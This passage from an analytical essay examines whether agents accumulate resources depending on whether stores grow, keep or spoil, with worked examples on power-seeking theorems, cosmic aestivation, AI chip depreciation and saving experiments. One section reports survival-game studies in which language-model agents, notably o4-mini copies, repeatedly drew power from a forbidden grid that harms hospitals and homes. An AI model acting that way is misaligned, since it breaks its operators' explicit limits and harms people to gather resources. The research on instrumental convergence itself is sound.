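Both limits fall to zero as β approaches 1. By this measure, an extremely patient agent gains almost nothing from holding a stock that it could always rebuild. This casts some doubt on Turner and colleagues' conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources. The conjecture is more plausible for resources that the agent may never have another chance to get, for example because rivals will take them.

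### A year spent saving

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* includes a small game in which an agent can either have candy forever or wait one period and then choose between chocolate and a hug, which also last forever. If the agent is very patient, waiting is best for two-thirds of goals, because two of the three lasting outcomes come after the wait. If it cares only about the next period, waiting is best for half of goals.

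We can add a store to a game like this. The following example is a new calculation that uses Turner and colleagues' method. Suppose a settler can either move to one of two nearby valleys today and stay there for good, or work for a year to save for a passage overseas and settle there. The savings will pay for a passage to any one of two ports if they lose value during the year, three if they keep their value, and five if they earn interest. The value of each valley and port is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely.

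Without discounting, the settler should go wherever is best. Each place is equally likely to be the best, so with n ports, saving is the right choice for n/(n + 2) of goals.

Now suppose the settler discounts the future by a factor of β per year and gets nothing from the year of work. The better valley is worth 2/3 on average. The best of n ports is worth n/(n + 1) on average, but the settler gets there a year later, so saving is worth β × n/(n + 1).

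| Savings | Ports | Goals that favour saving, no discounting | β at which the average values match | Goals that favour saving, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose value | 2 | 1/2 | none below 1 | 40.5% |
| Keep their value | 3 | 3/5 | 8/9 | 48.6% |
| Earn interest | 5 | 5/7 | 4/5 | 57.9% |

The last column is calculated as β² × n/(n + 2). The chance that both valleys are worth less than x is x², and we get the formula by averaging x² over the possible discounted values of the best port.

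When the savings keep their value and β is 0.9, saving is worth slightly more on average (0.675 against 0.667), but it is the better choice for slightly less than half of goals. TurnTrout's example of a student choosing between college and trade school has the same kind of mismatch between average value and share of goals.

The result also depends on whether the agent minds the year of work. If it doesn't, it can be much less patient and still gain by gathering. In the candy game, the waiting period has a random reward like every other state, so it is as likely to be pleasant as unpleasant. If the same were true of the settler's year, the average values would match at a β of 2/3 when savings keep their value and 1/2 when they earn interest.

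Tarsney suggests that the most interesting calculations would be about agents that have only a limited chance of gaining power and would lose a lot if they failed. In the settler's case, a risk of shipwreck has the same effect as discounting. If the settler has a 10% chance of drowning, and drowning is worth 0, the last column of the table also applies to a settler who doesn't discount. If the chance of drowning is 50%, going overseas is best for only about 18% of goals, even with five ports to choose from.

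The results depend heavily on the assumed numbers of ports. If every passage cost the same, a year's interest might make all the ports affordable or make no difference. If the settler valued the five ports equally because they were so similar, they would count as one, and saving would be best for only a third of goals. Thorstad's Dreamland objection, about many ways of counting sheep, applies here too.

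### The Bit Universe with leaking energy

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's version of the Bit Universe, an agent can burn cells long before it needs the energy. Suppose instead that energy lasts only one step, so the agent must use each unit in the step after it burns the cell.

In the earlier example, the agent wants to turn the four 0s in region A into 1s and doesn't care about region H, which has four burnable cells. It can burn one cell per region in each step. If energy doesn't leak, the agent can burn all of H first, hold four units, and then change the cells in A. If energy leaks, the agent burns a cell in H in the first step, burns another and changes a 0 in each of the next three steps, and changes the last 0 in the fifth. It never holds more than one unit, but it still burns all four cells in H.

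More generally, an agent with no deadline and no starting energy can reach any final state that it could have reached if it could store energy, because each change takes a single unit and the agent can burn a cell immediately before each one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusion that the agent burns all of H, or all but one cell, still holds under these conditions. If people lived in H, they would gain nothing from the agent's inability to store energy.

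Leaks can even increase the amount the agent burns. Suppose a second region, G, also has four burnable cells, and the agent doesn't care about G either. If half of all energy disappears on the way to A, the agent has to burn two cells for every 0 it changes, so it will burn all eight cells in H and G to get the score that four cells would otherwise have given it.

When the agent needs a lot of energy at once, it burns less if energy can't be stored. Suppose the four 0s are in four different regions, and the agent can't change any of them until the last step. If energy can be stored, the agent can burn four cells in H beforehand and change all four 0s at once. If energy lasts for only one step, only the cell it burns just before the end is useful, so it has no reason to burn the other three.

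The general theorems depend on storage less than one might expect. Theorem 2 concerns an agent that can get a better score with fuel from an ice field. One condition is that the field produces enough fuel in each step for the rest of the plan in the next, so the fuel only has to last until then. The drill can't wear out at all, because a cheap lunch must return it at every step.

### A project that needs everything at once

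Suppose an agent has an income of 10 units per period and wants to build something that requires 60 units at once. It starts with nothing and saves all its income.

| Return factor | Periods needed | Total income saved |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1.10 | 5 | 50 |
| R = 1 | 6 | 60 |
| R = 0.90 | 9 | 90 |
| R = 0.85 | 15 | 150 |
| R = 0.80 | never | |

In the last row, the agent loses 20% of its store each period, so the store can't exceed 10/0.2 = 50 units and the agent can never save enough for the project. In the other rows, an agent whose store spoils has to gather more in total than one whose store grows. The size of an agent's store can therefore be a misleading measure of how much it will take from its surroundings.

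The agent in the last row can still reach 60 units if it can raise its income to 15 units per period. It will then have enough after eight periods, having gathered 120 units. An income of 12 wouldn't be enough, because the store would approach 60 without reaching it. Spoilage can therefore give an agent a reason to gather faster, or to look for someone who already has 60 units.

The agent might also be able to build the project in stages, storing its resources in the unfinished work. If that work doesn't decay and the agent can use 10 units per period, it will finish in six periods even though its materials spoil quickly.

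The same example shows when extra resources give an agent more power in Tarsney's sense of inclusion. Suppose the agent has to finish within four periods and is given 20 units at the start. If the store holds steady or grows, the agent can now complete a project that would otherwise have been impossible. It has gained an outcome without losing any, as Tarsney's definition requires. If the store loses 20% per period, the agent will have only about 38 units after four periods, so the project is still impossible. The extra units are then useful only if the agent has some smaller or more immediate use for them.

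### Stores that an agent can't get rid of

Suppose guarding a vault costs more than its contents are worth. The owner can give the contents away and dismiss the guard, so it is still true that more resources never hurt. A holding cost makes that claim false only if the agent can't avoid the cost for free.

For example, suppose someone offers an agent a drum of solvent that it has a 20% chance of needing. If it needs the solvent, having the drum will save it €50. Otherwise, it will have to pay €20 for someone to take the drum away. The drum would be worth €10 on average if disposal were free, but the fee lowers that to −€6, so the agent should turn it down.

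The resource theorems assume that an agent can acquire and keep more resources without using up what the rest of its plan needs. In the proof of Theorem 1, for example, the agent can add some drilling to its plan and still have enough for everything else. If guarding the new fuel took tools that the plan needed elsewhere, the agent might have less to work with than before.

Theorem 3 can still apply when storage causes a limited loss. In the ice field example, the fuel gains the agent 4 points and disturbing the ice loses it at most 3, so drilling comes out at least 1 point ahead. If storing the fuel loses half a point, the agent still has a decisive reason to drill. If storing it loses 2 points, the agent may do better to leave the ice alone.

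A store can also take up the agent's time. Turner and colleagues don't discuss guard duty, but we can work out its effect with their method. Suppose a very patient agent has a store that gives it access to n places, but it has to spend at least every second period at a guard post. It can alternate between the post and its favourite place, or stay at the post. If the post and the places have independent random values between 0 and 1, as before, then:

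**average reward per period = 1/2 + n/(4(n + 2))**

With one place, the average is 7/12, the same as for the left side of Turner and colleagues' main example, where the agent also has to keep returning to one state. With four places, it is 2/3, which an agent without a store could get by settling in the better of two places. However many places the store makes available, the average stays below 3/4, which an agent that didn't have to guard a store could get from only three places. So a store can add many options and still leave its owner worse off, unless the owner can abandon it and return to its earlier options.

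Digital resources also have holding costs. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), extra copies of a trained AI model need computing power, memory, energy and maintenance, and the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can achieve. An agent can usually end these costs more easily than the fee for removing solvent, because it can switch off copies it no longer needs.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

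The saving models and the POWER theorems both average over possibilities, but for different reasons. The saving models average over incomes because the household doesn't know what it will earn. The agent in Turner and colleagues' model knows its own reward function, and the theorems average over reward functions because an observer might not know which one it has.

Levinstein and Rushing call this observer's measure "goal agnostic power". An agent has a lot of this power if it is likely to get what it wants, according to "*your* probability, not his". They point out that the agent doesn't care about the observer's beliefs, so this kind of power is mainly useful for forecasting what agents will do and deciding how to respond. To explain why an agent would prepare for surprises, we have to consider what the agent itself doesn't know.

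The choice between money, wine and cloth shows how much this matters. Suppose a thousand agents each have 100 units of money, which will buy 100 units of wine or cloth now but only 95 next year. Half of the agents will want wine next year and half will want cloth. A unit of the good an agent wants is worth 1 to it, and a unit of the other is worth 0.2. Both goods keep perfectly, and the agents can't exchange one for the other.

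An observer who averages over the two goals will rank money as the most powerful thing to hold, because it is worth 95 whichever good the agent wants, while wine and cloth are each worth 60 on average. But whether the agents hold money depends on whether they know what they will want. If they know, five hundred will buy wine and five hundred will buy cloth, because each can get 100 instead of 95. If they don't know, like the agents Kreps describes, all thousand will hold money. The observer is equally ignorant in both cases and would calculate the same averages.

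In this case, the choice with the most POWER isn't best for any agent that knows its own goals. So we can't infer from our uncertainty about agents' goals alone that they will keep their resources flexible.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply even if we know the agent's reward function. In that case, though, it is harder to answer Thorstad's objection to reassigning an agent's values. Thorstad adds that a theorem which leaves out designers' choices can show at most that designers need to exercise some judgement.

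The resource theorems leave out the agent's uncertainty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent gathers fuel only for uses it already knows about, not in case something goes wrong. Adding uncertainty could give the agent a reason to gather more than the theorems imply, or to wait before doing anything it can't reverse.

Compounding can lead agents to hold the same resource even when they know what they want. Suppose the money in the example earns 5% interest instead of losing value, while prices stay the same. It will buy 105 units of either good next year, compared with 100 today. All thousand agents should hold money until then, including those that have always known they wanted wine.

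## Which resources grow, keep or spoil

A few resources, such as young forests, grow by themselves. Money, energy and computer chips grow only when someone invests them, and in storage they keep or spoil. Money earns interest in a bank but not in a drawer, because the bank lends it to someone who invests it, for example by opening a bakery.

An investment is less useful than stored resources in an emergency. Someone who has invested in a bakery may not be able to get the money out quickly, and the bakery may fail. The return also depends on other people buying bread and repaying their loans, so an agent that planned to take everything from everyone else couldn't count on that return afterwards.

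### Money, energy and knowledge

Many central banks aim for prices to rise by about 2% a year. If they succeed, a banknote has a return factor of 1/1.02, or about 0.98, and loses a third of its purchasing power in 20 years. A bond that pays 4% interest has a return factor of 1.04/1.02, or about 1.02, and gains nearly half over the same time. So money can spoil or compound, depending on whether its owner lends it.

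How well energy keeps depends on what holds it. Coal can stay underground for millions of years, while a charged lithium battery typically loses a few per cent of its charge a month. Tritium, a fuel for nuclear fusion, decays by about 5.5% a year. Using energy to build solar panels is an investment, because the panels can produce more energy than it took to make them.

Storing energy usually also wastes some of it at the start, however short the storage. Suppose a battery returns 85% of the energy an agent puts in, minus a further 2% of its remaining charge for each month of storage, while pumping water up to a reservoir returns 80% no matter how long the agent waits. The battery is better for about the first three months, and the reservoir after that.

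Knowledge doesn't fit the stock equation, because an agent can use it without using it up. A proof still works after a thousand uses, and copying it takes almost no effort. But knowledge can spoil, because people forget skills they don't practise and stored information can go out of date. Last year's share prices, for example, won't help a trader much. Knowledge also tends to grow with use, since what an agent already knows helps it to learn more. An agent rarely has a reason to put off learning something that will stay useful, unless it will soon be easier to learn.

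### How long an AI chip lasts

Computing hardware is harder to classify, because a chip can work perfectly and still lose most of its value.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, physically wear out slowly. Zeoli (2026) collects figures on this in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. The operators of Delta, a US supercomputer, replaced about 0.4% of their A100 chips a year and 0.8% of their newer H100s. These rates are rough because they rest on only six replacements. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 older chips for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had one type of serious memory error. The 9% annual failure rate that people quote from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model counts interruptions, including memory errors, most of which a restart fixes. If 0.8% of chips fail each year, about 95% still work after six years.

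Chips become obsolete before they wear out. Google and Microsoft stopped offering three older types of chip in their clouds seven to nine years after launch, and Zeoli says none was retired because it had stopped working. Newer chips do more with the same electricity and floor space, and software makers eventually stop supporting the old ones.

The price of computing also falls, which is a reason to buy later. When discussing its results for the last quarter of 2025, Meta predicted that its cost per gigawatt of computing capacity would decrease significantly over time. Suppose prices fall by 30% a year, and an agent with enough money for 100 chips wants to do as much computing as possible within five years. If it buys now, it gets 500 chip-years of work. If it waits two years, it can buy 204 chips and use them for three years, which gives it 612. If it waits four years, it gets only 416.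 Ignoring wear and interest, it should buy about 2.8 years before its deadline, however far away the deadline is. Omohundro's point that an agent can use a resource for longer if it acquires it early is still true, but here that benefit outweighs the falling price only in those last 2.8 years.

These losses depend on what the agent wants the hardware for, so hardware has no single return factor. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π and already has enough chips loses less than 1% of its capacity a year, whatever new chips cost. An agent that rents out its chips, or competes with rivals who have better ones, loses far more. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) similarly distinguishes what a chip is worth to a company that uses it, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same capability would cost today.

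In its accounts, a company spreads the cost of a chip over the chip's expected useful life, so a $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The investor Michael Burry argues that the largest technology companies assume lives that are too long, and estimates that they will understate their costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responds that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

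In January 2025, Amazon and Meta revised their estimates of server life in opposite directions. Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation that year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta extended the expected life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which Hudson Labs reports cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion.

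Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doesn't consider this evidence of manipulation, because companies with different plans for replacing equipment can reasonably expect to use it for different lengths of time. A company that overestimates how long it will use its equipment also has to report the loss eventually. Amazon, for instance, recorded charges of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

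A long useful life doesn't show that a chip is a good store of value, even if Cooper is right about the accounts. Rajgopal points out that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment was a bad one. Zeoli thinks six years isn't too long a useful life, but that a chip earns much of its money early on. The evidence suggests that chips last for years but lose economic value considerably faster than they wear out.

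Companies can still accumulate chips by buying new ones faster than the old ones lose value. 李 (2026), in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, cites estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta will together invest about $750 billion in 2026, while their annual depreciation is about $116 billion. Their stock of equipment is growing because they keep adding to it, and it would shrink if they stopped.

Companies buy so many chips because they expect them to earn money. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 and will sell for $7,000 a year later. If it sits unused in a warehouse, its return factor is 0.7. If it earns $5,000 after running costs, its owner ends the year with $12,000, and the return factor is 1.2. If so many other companies buy chips that it earns only $2,000, the return factor is 0.9. Unlike a forest, a chip can't make its owner richer without customers or some other valuable use.

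### Saving energy until the universe cools

The cooling of the universe may give a much larger return on storage. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced alien civilisations may be saving their resources until the universe is much colder. They call this *aestivation*, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer, and propose it as a reason why we see no aliens. They assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and that how much a civilisation can compute is a good measure of what it can achieve.

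Their argument depends on a law of physics known as Landauer's limit. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 is disordered, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The disorder, or *entropy*, has to go somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T, then:

**minimum energy to erase one bit = kT ln 2**

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. A computer can avoid many erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards. But heat and quantum effects cause errors in any memory, and correcting an error requires an erasure.

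The coldest natural surroundings are usually the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which fills space at about 2.7 K. At that temperature, one joule can erase at most about 4 × 10^22 bits. The radiation cools as space expands, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the universe will reach a minimum of about 2.7 × 10^−30 K after about 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as now. By this reasoning, the energy in the Earth's mass could eventually power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

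The number of joules in a store stays the same, but the computing they can do compounds. This growth will eventually be only about 6% per billion years, because distances between far-apart galaxies will double every 12 billion years. An agent with an annual discount factor of 0.96 would never wait for that. Even a patient agent would gain nothing by waiting if its chance of losing the store were more than about one in 17 billion each year. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilisation would face very few risks, and could pause its minds so that the wait seemed to take no time.

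A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could convert the remaining mass into energy would lose almost nothing by letting stars burn while it waited. A civilisation limited to nuclear fusion would lose much of its fuel.

Sandberg and colleagues themselves consider the full gain of 10^30 unrealistic. At the minimum temperature, a computer the size of a galaxy supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from a single erasure. They consider about 10^−8 K more realistic, because below that temperature most errors come from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't prevent. At 10^−8 K, a joule can erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can now.

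Unlike the owner of the EverBetter Wine, the civilisation also has a reason to stop waiting at some point, because the temperature has a minimum. This minimum exists because a universe with constant *dark energy*, the unknown cause of its accelerating expansion, produces a faint radiation that never cools. Freese and Kinney show in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that if dark energy weakens over time, the temperature can keep falling.

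A civilisation might then be able to compute forever with a limited amount of energy by alternating activity with hibernation, as the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979. Suppose it uses half its remaining energy in each era, and each joule does twice as much computing as in the era before. It uses 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 of its original energy, but does the same amount of computing each time. Freese and Kinney add that it could store only a finite number of memories, so it would eventually have to forget some.

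### Why a civilisation needn't sleep

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that *negentropy*, rather than energy, limits erasure. Negentropy is the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become with the same energy. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any temperature.

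Landauer's limit is still correct, but Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy has to go into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of hot and cold matter that could absorb it instead. Suppose a civilisation has two identical blocks, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, and each needs one joule to warm by one degree. An ideal engine can use the heat flowing between them to power a machine that moves entropy from a computer's memory into the colder block. This can continue until both blocks are at 250 K. The largest number of bits the machine can erase is:

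**ln[250²/(400 × 100)] / (k ln 2) ≈ 5 × 10^22**

The temperature of the sky makes no difference to this number, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

The blocks still contain all their original heat, and the civilisation can erase more bits by releasing it into the sky. Waiting helps with this second step because a colder sky allows many more erasures. With ideal machines, the civilisation can do the first step early and still erase as many bits in total as if it had left both blocks alone until the end. It loses part of the later gain only if it lets waste heat escape into the sky too soon, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating seed corn.

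This objection refutes the case for sleeping, because a civilisation has no reason to stay inactive while it controls matter that can still absorb entropy. It doesn't refute the whole case for saving, since the civilisation may still have a reason to store heat until the sky is colder. The same reasoning applies to any activity that uses up negentropy, such as moving stars around to make art.

Bennett and colleagues also argue that a civilisation that had used up all its temperature differences could enclose some background radiation in an insulated container and put entropy there without losing control of it. It would then have reason to wait only after it had taken control of and fully exploited all the matter it could reach. This argument is less certain, because their model ignores the limits of insulation and other complications. If it is right, the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation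 an extra reason to acquire matter, even matter that is otherwise useless.

A civilisation may still have reason to work slowly. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, a computer that uses its energy 10,000 times more slowly stays cooler and can erase up to ten times as many bits in total. Bennett and colleagues agree that slower steps waste less energy through friction, but point out that more errors build up during each one, so there is a best speed.

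### Matter that moves out of reach

A civilisation that stays at home also loses access to distant matter. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a spacecraft that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies, however long it travels. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies if we set out now at close to the speed of light. He calculates that about three of them move out of reach each year. The loss rate is about one part in 5 billion a year.

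Ord sees little reason to hurry, because losing 1% of the reachable volume of the universe would take about 50 million years. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion.

Over billions of years, the losses become serious. The table combines Ord's figures with the cooling of the universe, for a civilisation that stays at home until it is ready to compute. It assumes that every galaxy is equally useful and that all entropy goes into the sky, as Sandberg and colleagues do. The last column compares the total computing this civilisation could do with what it could do if it set out now and computed at today's temperature.

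| Years of delay | Galaxies still reachable | Erasures per joule (today = 1) | Total computing (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80% | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| 10 billion | 20% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 150 billion | 55 galaxies | 6,000 | 0.00002 |
| 1.4 trillion | 55 galaxies (by then merged) | 10^30 | 3 × 10^21 |

For a long time, the civilisation loses matter faster than the remaining matter becomes more useful. After about 150 billion years, it can reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around our own. It then has nothing more to lose from the expansion, and cooling eventually makes up for the earlier losses if the gain is 10^30. With the more realistic gain of 270 million, the total would reach only about 0.7 of its starting value.

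But the civilisation can avoid this choice by spreading out first and saving what it acquires. The aliens that Sandberg and colleagues describe do this before they sleep, and Bennett and colleagues also think a civilisation has reason to take control of matter early. Expansion is a bigger problem for an agent that needs its resources in one place. According to Ord, a spacecraft that has to return can go only half as far, which leaves an eighth of the volume within reach. Bringing matter home also uses much of it as fuel. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation would end up with at most 7.7% of the mass it could reach, which is still about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster.

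## How learning agents, people and foragers treat their stores

Researchers can observe what computer programs, students and jays do with things they store, though they can't observe a civilisation waiting for the universe to cool. Most of this evidence shows only that an agent accumulates, and nearly every view in this debate predicts some accumulation. To tell the views apart, an experimenter has to change only the return on storage, and very few have done so.

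### Programs that learn to save

Economists usually calculate the best saving plan, but a program can also learn one by *reinforcement learning*, adjusting its behaviour by trial and error to get more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2026) simulated 50 households that learn this way over 50 quarters. Each earns 1 unit a quarter while employed and 0.47 while unemployed, has a 6% chance of losing its job each quarter, and can't borrow. The discount factor β is 0.97 and savings earn about 1% a quarter, so βR is about 0.98. A household that understood its situation perfectly would therefore save only as a precaution.

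The households start with a nearly correct estimate of what savings are worth and revise it every quarter. When a household loses its job, it does worse than it expected, so it lowers its estimate, most for amounts close to what it has saved and less for larger amounts. Having more savings now seems a bigger advantage than before, so the household saves more.

Households that have been unemployed more spend less than others with the same income and savings, but the effect is small. A household that had always been unemployed would spend only about 0.04 units a quarter less than one that had never been. On average, though, the learning households spend more than they would under the best plan. In a separate test, a household that kept its job for several quarters in a row came to spend too much at every level of savings. An agent that learns only from its own experience may therefore take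 too few precautions against things that rarely happen to it.

Kaplowitz never changes the return, so we can't tell whether these households would hold less if their savings spoiled. Partway through, *Learning from zero* (2021) permanently changes the random process behind its saving problem, and all three of its learning programs permanently change their consumption in response. But one such change doesn't show how the size of a store depends on R.

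### Language models with money

Many people now ask language models how much to save. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, collected requests for advice from about 1,000 US adults and sent them to GPT-5.2. They then simulated people who followed the model's advice every year from age 22, updating the figures in the requests as these people's finances changed. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, and they typically retired with over $1 million.

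To reproduce this much saving in a standard life-cycle model, Choukhmane and colleagues had to set β at 1.034, with a curvature of 5.3. A β above 1 means next year's enjoyment counts for more than this year's. Gemini 3 Flash's advice implied a higher β, 1.054. When the researchers replaced people's own requests with a detailed one that mentioned life-cycle planning, GPT-5.2's β fell to 0.99, so the patience we infer from a model's advice depends partly on how the request is worded. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may also recommend high saving because people tend to save less than they are told to.

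GPT-5.2 was much better at recommending that people build a reserve than at recommending that they use it. When the simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about half too, even though they had savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls after a job loss. In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were at most 4% of the person's wealth, in line with a popular rule of thumb. Someone who valued savings only as a means would draw on them more readily, so this advice looks more like habit than instrumental reasoning.

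Language models that manage their own money can also be slow to spend it. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a Nepalese town where 100 language-model agents could work, shop and run businesses. They gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. After 311 simulated hours, or about 13 days, these agents still held 96.7% of the money. Two estimates of the share they spent were 3% and 4%, compared with 20% to 50% for human households, although 13 days is a short time to spend a windfall.

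These agents may not have wanted to accumulate anything. Those that owned businesses also rarely changed their prices, even when twelve times as many tourists came, so perhaps they tended to leave things as they were. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the model with another, the median agent's wealth fell by 23%. *S²-MAS* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast between two models that made decisions for simulated Chinese households. When income rose by 229 yuan over three months, one model kept 92% of the gain as cash, and the other increased spending by 271 yuan.

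None of these comparisons isolates the return on savings. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) comes closer by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, at interest rates from 5% to 200% a year. GPT-4 chose the later sum more often as the rate rose, especially when it reasoned step by step, but GPT-3.5's choices didn't change with the rate. Both models are now old. Each choice was hypothetical and separate from the others, so nothing accumulated. Because every rate was at least 5%, the results also don't show what a model does when its store shrinks.

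### Games of survival and control

Some researchers have looked more directly for a drive to acquire resources. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a game in which four copies of a language model try to survive for 13 turns. Each copy uses 1 unit of power a turn, however much it holds, and needs 12.5 units in all to survive. Its store neither grows nor spoils. It can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid that serves hospitals and homes. The instructions forbid using the grid and explain that doing so harms people.

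In the easiest version, each copy starts with 30 units of power that the rules don't let the others steal, and gathering more can't help it survive. But with nine of the eleven models, the four copies together gathered more than the 50 units they would have needed if they had started with nothing. Copies of OpenAI's o4-mini gathered nearly 300 units per game, mostly by using the forbidden grid about 27 times.

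A copy with nothing else to do loses nothing by gathering power, because waiting also takes a turn. That explains why extra power wouldn't hurt the copy, but not why the copy would harm people to get it. Poor judgement may be part of the reason. On turn 5 of one game, a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash called its 16 units "dangerously low", though at most nine turns remained.

Need made a difference for some models. When each copy started with only 10 units, copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid about 31 times per game, compared with 20 when they started with 30. Copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it in either case, and fewer than half of them survived when power was scarce. Mohammadi and Yavari varied how much the agents started with, but not what happened to it in storage. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a similar game in which agents use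 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put. These amounts don't depend on the size of the store either.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to seek *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Empowerment resembles POWER, but it counts distinguishable outcomes and ignores how good they are. An agent that can reliably bring about any of 8 equally distinct outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that can bring about any of 16 has 4.

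In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, these agents collected wood and saplings, built crafting tables, made tools and fought off zombies. They completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements without any reward for doing so. Agents that Ji and colleagues rewarded only for staying alive didn't learn the more complex crafting.

Ji and colleagues measured the agent's control over its inventory, and an agent can hardly control what it carries without picking things up. Their result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the view that agents gather resources to keep their options open. What an agent like this acquires depends on which outcomes its designers measure. In their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot walked to the middle of the arena when they measured control over its whole body and a ball, but to the ball when they measured control over the ball alone.

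Earlier experiments calculated POWER itself in small grid-world mazes, where an agent moves from cell to cell. When β is close to 0, POWER is highest at junctions, because an agent there can reach several cells in one step. When β is 0.99, it is highest in a few central cells, from which the agent can reach the whole maze quickly. These calculations assume an agent that always finds the best route, so they don't show what agents learn to do, and the agent has nothing to store.

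### People who save in the laboratory

Psychologists and economists have run cleaner tests on people. In a typical experiment, players receive a random income in each round and decide how much of it to spend. The experimenters choose how spending turns into prize money, so they can calculate the best plan and compare it with what people do. They can also impose a discount factor by giving the game a chance of ending after each round. If that chance is 4%, a player should weight the next round by 0.96.

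John Hey and Valentino Dardanoni used this method in *Optimal Consumption under Uncertainty* (1988). Their players didn't follow the best plan, but when conditions such as the return on savings changed, they mostly changed their spending in the direction the theory predicted.

Risk also affects how much people save. In *Precautionary Saving and Social Learning across Generations* (2003), Parker Ballinger, Michael Palumbo and Nathaniel Wilcox found that players whose incomes varied a lot saved more than players whose incomes varied a little, as models with a target stock predict. But players tended to save too little early in the game, and did better if they could learn from someone who had already played.

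People also save better with practice. In *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments* (2009), Alexander Brown, Zhikang Chua and Colin Camerer found that players saved too little at first but came close to the best plan within four simulated lifetimes. In a second experiment, thirsty players rewarded with sips of a drink overspent more when the sips came immediately. People therefore seem to err in the opposite direction from GPT-5.2's advice. The theory predicts fairly well how their saving will change, but not how much they will save at first.

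### Animals that lose their caches

Animals that hide food often lose it to thieves. In *Reciprocal Pilferage and the Evolution of Food-Hoarding Behavior* (2003), Stephen Vander Wall and Stephen Jenkins report typical losses of 2% to 30% a day. At 2% a day, about 16% of a hoard would be left after three months. At 30%, half would be gone in two days.

Malte Andersson and John Krebs argued in *On the Evolution of Hoarding Behaviour* (1978) that hoarding can survive such losses only if the hoarder is more likely than other animals to find what it hid. Suppose a seed is worth five times as much to a bird in winter as in autumn. A bird that recovers half its seeds gets back 2.5 times the value of what it gave up. If ten birds are equally likely to find each seed, the hoarder gets back only half the value of what it gave up, and its neighbours share the rest without having stored anything. Vander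 Wall and Jenkins add that hoarders can tolerate much theft if they also steal from one another.

Western scrub-jays provide one of the best tests of whether foragers respond to the return on storage. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide both (*Episodic-like Memory during Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays*, 1998). Jays that had learned that worms rot searched for worms after four hours, but for peanuts after 124 hours. Other jays, whose worms the experimenters had always replaced with fresh ones, still preferred to search for worms after 124 hours.

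After that experiment on which store a jay goes back to, Clayton and colleagues tested what jays choose to store (*Food Caching by Western Scrub-Jays Is Sensitive to the Conditions at Recovery*, 2005). When perishable food had always gone bad by the time the jays recovered it, they hid less of it and more food that lasts. Jays whose perishable food stayed fresh did not make this change. The groups differed only in what happened to the food in storage, so this is close to a pure test of R. The result doesn't require that the jays planned ahead, since they could have learned to stop doing something that turned out badly.

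In *Energetic Reserves of Marsh Tits* (1992), Andrew Hurly reports that marsh tits with a variable food supply stored more food and put on more fat than those with a constant one. This resembles precautionary saving and suggests that neither the theory nor the behaviour requires an agent that can do the calculations.

### Spoilage, time and theft

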